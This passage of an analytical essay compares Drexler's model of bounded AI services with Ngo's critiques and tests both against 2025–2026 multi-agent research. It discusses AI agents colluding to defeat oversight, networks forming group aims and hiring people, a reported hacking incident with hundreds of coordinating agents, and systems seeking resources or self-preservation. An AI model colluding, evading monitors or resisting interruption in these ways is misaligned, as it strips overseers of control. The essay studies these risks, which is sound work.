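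Shah nevertheless placed Drexler's model among the 20 best things that the field of AI alignment had produced. He also called the single AGI that Drexler criticised "a bit of a strawman". He had read the report three or four times before summarising it, but often found it hard to tell what exactly Drexler was arguing. In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo had found the model most valuable as a research agenda, and in 2020 Vojta Kovarik drew up a list of research questions about systems of AI services, with examples and a scheme for classifying them. When Shah prepared a summary of that work for his newsletter, he remarked on how little follow-up Drexler's report had received.

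### The exchange of April 2022

Ngo (2022) returned to Drexler's model in *Intuitions about solving hard problems*, a forum post about research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He suggested that a breakthrough on a hard scientific problem usually depends on an insight that its discoverer can explain in a compelling way, such as Einstein's idea that time is relative. He then listed and assessed the insights behind several approaches to alignment. The core claim of Drexler's framework, as Ngo described it, was that developers will by default train models on bounded tasks and combine those models to do more complex tasks. Ngo thought this "dramatically underrates the importance of general intelligence" and the gains from making single models larger.

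Elsewhere in the list, he went further than in 2019, when his doubts about myopia mainly concerned the overseer. He now rejected the broader idea, which he associated with the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, that a myopic agent could be capable while having no incentive for long-term misbehaviour. He argued that an agent that acts competently over long periods must do some thinking directed at long periods, and that "we don't know how to stop that cognition from being goal-directed". On this argument, the length of the work matters more than the length of a training episode, so a service that runs a five-year research programme has to think five years ahead, however its developers trained it.

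This gives Ngo a more direct link between useful work and dangerous goals, but it is an argument from ignorance, and somebody might still find a way to separate the two. Drexler had told Shah that flexible computation in pursuit of a bounded task "seems simply useful", regardless of the planning horizon or the knowledge involved. He thus saw no special danger in a system that thinks about the distant future, as long as its task has an end. Dai's cancer plan is a problem for that view, because the plan was dangerous even though the task of writing it was bounded.

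Ngo had also become less impressed by proposals to supervise complex work by splitting it up. He wrote that people already do this whenever they evaluate something, so anyone proposing it has to explain how to split the work. He saw little progress on that, apart from possible exceptions such as cross-examination. His remark also applies to Drexler's hopes for oversight, because reviewing a plan in fifty parts helps only if a flaw shows up in at least one part or in how the parts fit together.

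Drexler answered in the comments, objecting first to Ngo's test. He wrote that alignment is an engineering task, because its purpose is to make something, and that engineers usually succeed by improving and combining many components. He cited spaceflight and the progress of computing from vacuum tubes to nanoscale electronics as hard problems that people solved without any special insight. He argued that it would be a mistake to ask which component solved the hard part. Drexler added that he had never offered his model as a solution to alignment. He had suggested that the problems would probably arise in a different setting from the one people assumed, and that some would be easier there and others harder.

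Ngo had already allowed that alignment might turn out to be mostly engineering, if caution with existing methods was enough. He doubted that it would be, because he saw the problem as adversarial. He thought the optimisation that makes a system generally intelligent also pushes it towards misalignment by default. A rocket does not try to evade its safety checks, so spaceflight is a poor comparison if Ngo is right. Drexler's design is meant to avoid this problem by using components that have no reason to work against their engineers. The comparison is fair only if such components can do the work required, and the two men had disagreed about that since 2019.

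Drexler replied that his model, with its service for developing new services, was a way of thinking about how to implement general intelligence and "not a substitute for it". This answers the complaint if general intelligence means the range of things a whole system can do. It doesn't address the gains from making single models larger, and Drexler said less about those. He wrote that the capabilities of large language models should change people's expectations, but that they had not persuaded him that skills of "societal scale and diversity" must or will end up in "an undifferentiated blob of computation".

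Language models had undermined one of his arguments of 2019. Their developers train them to predict text, a single task that draws on both organic chemistry and ancient Greek, so a very broad set of skills can be trained end to end. Drexler could still be right that the skills have few direct links with one another, even within one network. But his plan for oversight required a channel between separate services that someone could monitor, and a single network would not have one.

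Another commenter, who worked on safety-critical systems, thought the same years had vindicated Drexler. DeepMind had gone from AlphaGo, which plays Go, to AlphaZero, then to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and to Ithaca, which restores damaged Greek inscriptions. The commenter saw this as a repeatable engineering process for producing superhuman systems that were not generally intelligent, and suggested that general intelligence might be an inefficient way to solve problems. Critics in 2019 had doubted that narrow systems could keep improving like this, the commenter recalled, and asked whether the last three years had justified that doubt. Ngo, who had not shared it, had expected narrow AI to replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs, so DeepMind's record fits his forecast for the early period as well as it fits Drexler's.

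### Foundation models

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 forum post, endorses many parts of the model, "perhaps even the core elements", but argues that Drexler neglected something important, foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. According to the post, the report gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, though Drexler may not have meant this.

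Drexler's emails suggest that he didn't. He had written in them about components that serve many purposes and services that developers train together, and a large shared model is an extreme case of both. A company that adapts such a model to translation still sells a bounded service, in which a customer submits a document and gets a translation back. But the abilities behind the service are now in a single system, much as Ngo had expected. Ngo had also expected such a system to pursue goals, whereas a shared model can supply many services without having any open-ended goal of its own.

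A shared foundation model weakens Drexler's safeguards against collusion, which included different training histories and opposed objectives. If developers use the same model to build a service that proposes plans and another that criticises them, they can still give the services opposed objectives, but the services will share most of their training history. Any flaw that the shared training left in one is likely to be in the other.

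## What the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show

### General models and specialised ones

By 2025 the leading AI companies were building their products on general models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran eight such models on six kinds of work. The same models searched the web, did a junior financial analyst's tasks, planned moves in Minecraft, handled office chores, repaired software and operated a computer from the command line. A reader of Drexler's report in 2019 would have expected a different system for each job.

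Ngo was therefore closer to right about the form of the leading systems, and Drexler has conceded much of this. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, a June 2025 essay in his newsletter *AI Prospects*, Drexler admitted that he "had no idea of the potential strength and generality of LLMs" (large language models) when he wrote the report, and that training models on everything at once had "proved unexpectedly powerful".

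Drexler still expects specialised models to prevail over general ones, and he blames the delay partly on a shortage of expertise. The people qualified to choose a cardiology model's training data and judge its answers are in hospitals and universities, and they seldom know machine learning. AI companies found it easier to fund larger general models. He expects the obstacle to shrink as AI systems help cardiologists train their own models.

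Drexler's economic case starts from the cost of training a model, which grows roughly with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) multiplied by the amount of training text. Developers get the best results by increasing both together, so the cost grows with the square of the model's size. One model with 500 billion parameters costs as much to train as 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 models with 5 billion each. The 10,000 small models have 100 times as many parameters in total, and Drexler infers that they can hold up to 100 times as much information.

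That inference holds only if the small models learn different things. Each of them must be able to read, follow instructions and reason before its knowledge of cardiology is useful, and 10,000 models that all learn these skills separately waste much of the extra capacity. Ngo made the same complaint about duplicated faculties in 2019. In Drexler's current picture, a few large models handle comprehension, context and high-level reasoning, while small ones supply depth in particular fields, which partly answers the complaint. Generality becomes "a specialized role". But this concentrates general reasoning in a few systems, which Drexler's 2019 model did not require.

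Ngo's forecast for the early period has proved less accurate. He thought that deep learning might imitate lawyers and other professionals without learning to reason in general ways. In November 2026 the Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026) wrote in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that major breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning had convinced industry insiders that superintelligence was imminent. Anthropic had just made one of them, on what Mills called a "Holy Grail" problem. A system cannot solve an open problem by imitating an existing solution. But success in mathematics doesn't establish equally good judgement in law or management, because mathematics is especially suited to AI training: computers can check proofs, and training can reward correct ones. Ngo's mistake weakens Drexler's case more than his own, because it was part of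 his concession that limited services would transform society long before general systems arrived.

Ngo had also offered to drop his point about researchers' bias towards agents if the field came to consider supervised learning as serious a route to general AI as reinforcement learning. This has largely happened, because models that first learn by predicting text have been successful.

### Single agents and teams

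Ngo and Shah had agreed that their dispute depended on how well tasks divide. Kim and colleagues measured this by comparing a single agent, which keeps its whole working history in one place, with several kinds of team. Some teams had a coordinator that assigned the work and combined the results, some had members who debated as equals, and others had members who worked alone until a final step combined their answers. The researchers gave the single agent and the teams the same instructions, tools and computing budget, so that a team could not do better merely by using more computation. They tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task.

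The results below are for teams with a coordinator, averaged over the models. The changes are relative, so the gain in financial analysis means that success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with a coordinated team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −3.1% |
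| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% |

Across all tasks and team types, the average change was −0.3%. The financial work split naturally among agents. One studied regulatory news, another read company filings, a third assessed the effects on operations, and the coordinator merged their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the item. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and checking the inventory to another, though every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages between them used computation the team needed for planning.

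Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to how teams handle information. A single agent can consult everything it has seen, but team members must compress what they know into messages, which loses some of it. Ngo had made much the same argument from his experience of writing his essay. The experiment supports Ngo on tasks where each step depends on the last, and Drexler on tasks that split into parallel parts.

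The researchers also fitted an equation to their results, in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236 × P, where P is the single agent's success rate on a standardised scale. The effect reaches zero at P = 0.17, a success rate of about 45%, and above that level extra agents tend to do harm. If this holds, teams of agents are most useful on tasks that models usually fail, and they lose their advantage as models improve. That fits Shah's revised forecast, in which structured systems do the hardest work and integrated systems gradually take over the rest.

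The threshold is only a loose guide. The estimate of 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the exact crossing point is uncertain. Teams of equals did 5.6% better than the single agent at office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time. Coordinated teams did much worse than the single agent at command-line work, where it succeeded only 34.4% of the time. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and no team had more than four members.

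Anthropic reported a much larger advantage for teams. Its *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes a product in which a lead Claude agent divides up a question and sends subagents to search different sources at the same time. In Anthropic's internal tests, a team built from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone, according to *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude*, a summary by the software company ZenML. Anthropic's account persuaded the programmer Simon Willison (2025), who had seen little reason to run several prompts in parallel when one carefully written prompt would usually do.

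However, Anthropic did not hold the team and the single agent to the same budget. The team uses about 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as an ordinary chat, and token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from doing more work, and a single agent with the same budget might have closed part of the gap. Searching many sources is also among the easiest tasks to divide. The result shows that a team can be worth paying for, but Kim and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence about whether dividing the work is efficient.

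Coordination evidently takes more effort as AI teams grow, as it does in human organisations. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) takes its name from Fred Brooks's classic book on why adding programmers to a late project makes it later. In its experiments on building applications, the number of tokens used per agent fell until a team had about eight members and then rose, while total use kept growing. Drexler had taken encouragement from the long record of specialists dividing up complex work, but that record also includes the effort of coordinating them.

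These teams don't fit Drexler's or Ngo's 2019 picture neatly. The agents divide the work, as Drexler expected, but they have the same underlying abilities, because Kim and colleagues used one model in each combination and the members of a team were copies of the same general system. Ngo's picture fits poorly with developers' choice to divide the work at all. He had also expected competition to remove readable connections, but agents often exchange ordinary text that a person can read.

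In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler now predicts that models will stop exchanging text and pass each other embeddings instead, an option he had raised with Shah in 2019. He still counts clearly defined interfaces among the safety benefits of divided systems, but that benefit would be smaller if people couldn't read the messages.

### People and decisions

Ngo predicted that companies would remove executives who could no longer improve on an AI's decisions, whereas Drexler thought people in power would want to keep the choice. AI leaders argued over a version of this question in November 2026. Mills reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Their reasoning, as she reported it, is close to Ngo's. They thought that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, keeping people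 in control looks irrational, or even unethical.

Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had said people would want AI to take over in "life-critical" cases, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected any "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

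Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports Amodei's view that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". But he said that giving AI more agency in driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software end to end is "clearly desirable in many cases" (Ya Libnan, *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI*, 2026).

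All three executives say publicly that people should keep making the largest decisions, as Drexler predicted. This is modest support, because such statements are easy to make and Ngo's prediction was about what competition would make companies do. The remark about weapons describes that kind of pressure, although Drexler had already made an exception for defence systems that must react quickly. Tasks are also hard to separate from decisions. Writing software end to end involves many choices about what the software should do, and a person who approves only the finished product may not notice most of them.

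### Automated AI research

Drexler's forecast about research has been more accurate. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's codebase in September 2026 and was speeding up the development of the next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). This resembles the process Drexler described in 2019, in which no model has to rewrite itself.

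He was less accurate about the tools. He expected developers to automate each research job with a specialised system, and saw no benefit in combining them. But at Anthropic, one family of general models writes most of the code. The 90% figure doesn't measure how much of the research itself AI has taken over, because it doesn't cover who chooses the experiments or judges the results.

More specialised systems exist too. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler cites NovelSeek, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, in which several agents develop training methods and network designs for particular scientific tasks. It resembles his service for developing new services. He also cites Stanford's Biomni, in which a language model directs 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Biomni has the many specialised components he wanted, but a general model decides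 which to use.

Drexler was comfortable with basic AI research running with little human involvement, but Amodei has said that it may make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems autonomously. If each generation of models does more of the work on the next, a flaw in one can affect its successor before anyone releases either as a product.

### How the argument is put now

A group at Google DeepMind has revived much of Drexler's forecast without his optimism about safety. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) credit his model as a precedent for their "patchwork AGI hypothesis". They suggest that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents that have complementary skills and delegate work to one another, even though no single agent is generally intelligent. In their example, one agent plans a financial report, others find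 documents, extract figures and analyse trends, and the first agent combines the results.

They argued partly that the most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so customers choose cheaper ones that are good enough, and developers build systems to direct each job to a suitable model. They also argued that no single model had all the necessary abilities, noting that most models in 2025 could not complete software tasks that took a person three hours. This second reason weakens as single models improve. The cost argument can still hold, because even a model that can do everything may be needlessly expensive for simple jobs such as sorting invoices.

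Unlike Drexler, Tomašev and colleagues argue that the agents in such a network can form a group agent, much as people form a corporation, and that the group may have aims that none of its members has. This is close to Ngo's claim that a system of services would come to act like an agent. Tomašev and colleagues also consider networks that set their own objectives and hire people for narrow jobs, which reverses the arrangement Drexler hoped for.

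A network of this kind might also arrive unnoticed, because there would be no single system for a developer to test. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone. They would confine agents to controlled markets, cut off from the open internet and real financial systems, and have people check agents' outputs before these affect the outside world. Ngo's economic objection to bounded services applies here too, since much of an agent's commercial value comes from acting in the real economy, and keeping the markets closed would therefore be costly.

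The group lists as an advantage that agents may be copies of one model, because copies are less likely to work at cross purposes. Drexler's safeguards against collusion call for systems that differ from one another. Developers who make agents alike so that they cooperate smoothly therefore lose some protection against collusion.

Drexler restated his position in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later essay that draws together 27 articles. He accepts that a system persistently pursuing an unbounded goal would tend to seek resources and preserve itself, but he denies that high intelligence requires such a goal. Like a reader who replied to Ngo in 2019, he argues that developers select for different things than evolution did. In his view, a model can reason about self-preservation without making it a central goal.

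He would run large projects the way institutions do. Competing AI systems would propose and criticise plans, people would choose among the plans with AI advice, and specialised systems would carry out bounded tasks with fixed budgets while others monitored the results. "Completing an assignment on time and budget", he writes, "isn't an open-ended objective". This is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence must be an unbounded agent. But Ngo had mainly argued that competition would favour such agents, and the essay gives less reason to think organisations would keep paying for rival planners, monitors and human decision-makers if a simpler arrangement were cheaper.

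The essay also relies on giving AI systems opposing roles to prevent collusion. But MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes a 2026 hacking incident in which hundreds of AI agents exchanged messages and coordinated, so having many agents is not enough by itself to prevent collusion.

In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler warns that a model specialised in directing other components "could direct enormous AI resources while in itself having minimal capabilities". The overseer service that Ngo described in 2019 poses the same problem. Drexler proposes limiting what the coordinating model knows and which services it can access. That could work for a narrow project, but a coordinator that must handle arbitrary tasks needs a wide range of services, and each restriction makes it less useful.

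*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), a position paper, defends specialisation more directly. It argues that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way and that AI can be extremely useful without generality. If the first claim is right, it weakens Ngo's argument from the human precedent, because people would not be an example of general intelligence. That claim has less effect on his economic argument, which needs only a system broad enough to replace many narrower ones.

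Ngo's recent work blurs the contrast between agents and systems of parts. He is looking for a theory of intelligent agency that applies at every scale, and has proposed treating an agent as a coalition of smaller, cooperating agents. Researchers might then detect lies or unusual behaviour by monitoring which smaller agents are active inside a model. Ngo accepts that this would not be fully reliable, because low-level parts could combine in ways that researchers could not predict from the activity of the higher-level parts.

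Sceptics reply that an AI system's components need not behave like agents, and that describing them that way may add little. The theory is unfinished and does not show that Ngo's forecast was right. But if an agent can be a coalition, an AI system made of many bounded parts could still have goals of its own as a whole. To find out, researchers would have to study how the parts behave together, including what the system does when its task gives it a reason to seek more resources or avoid interruption.
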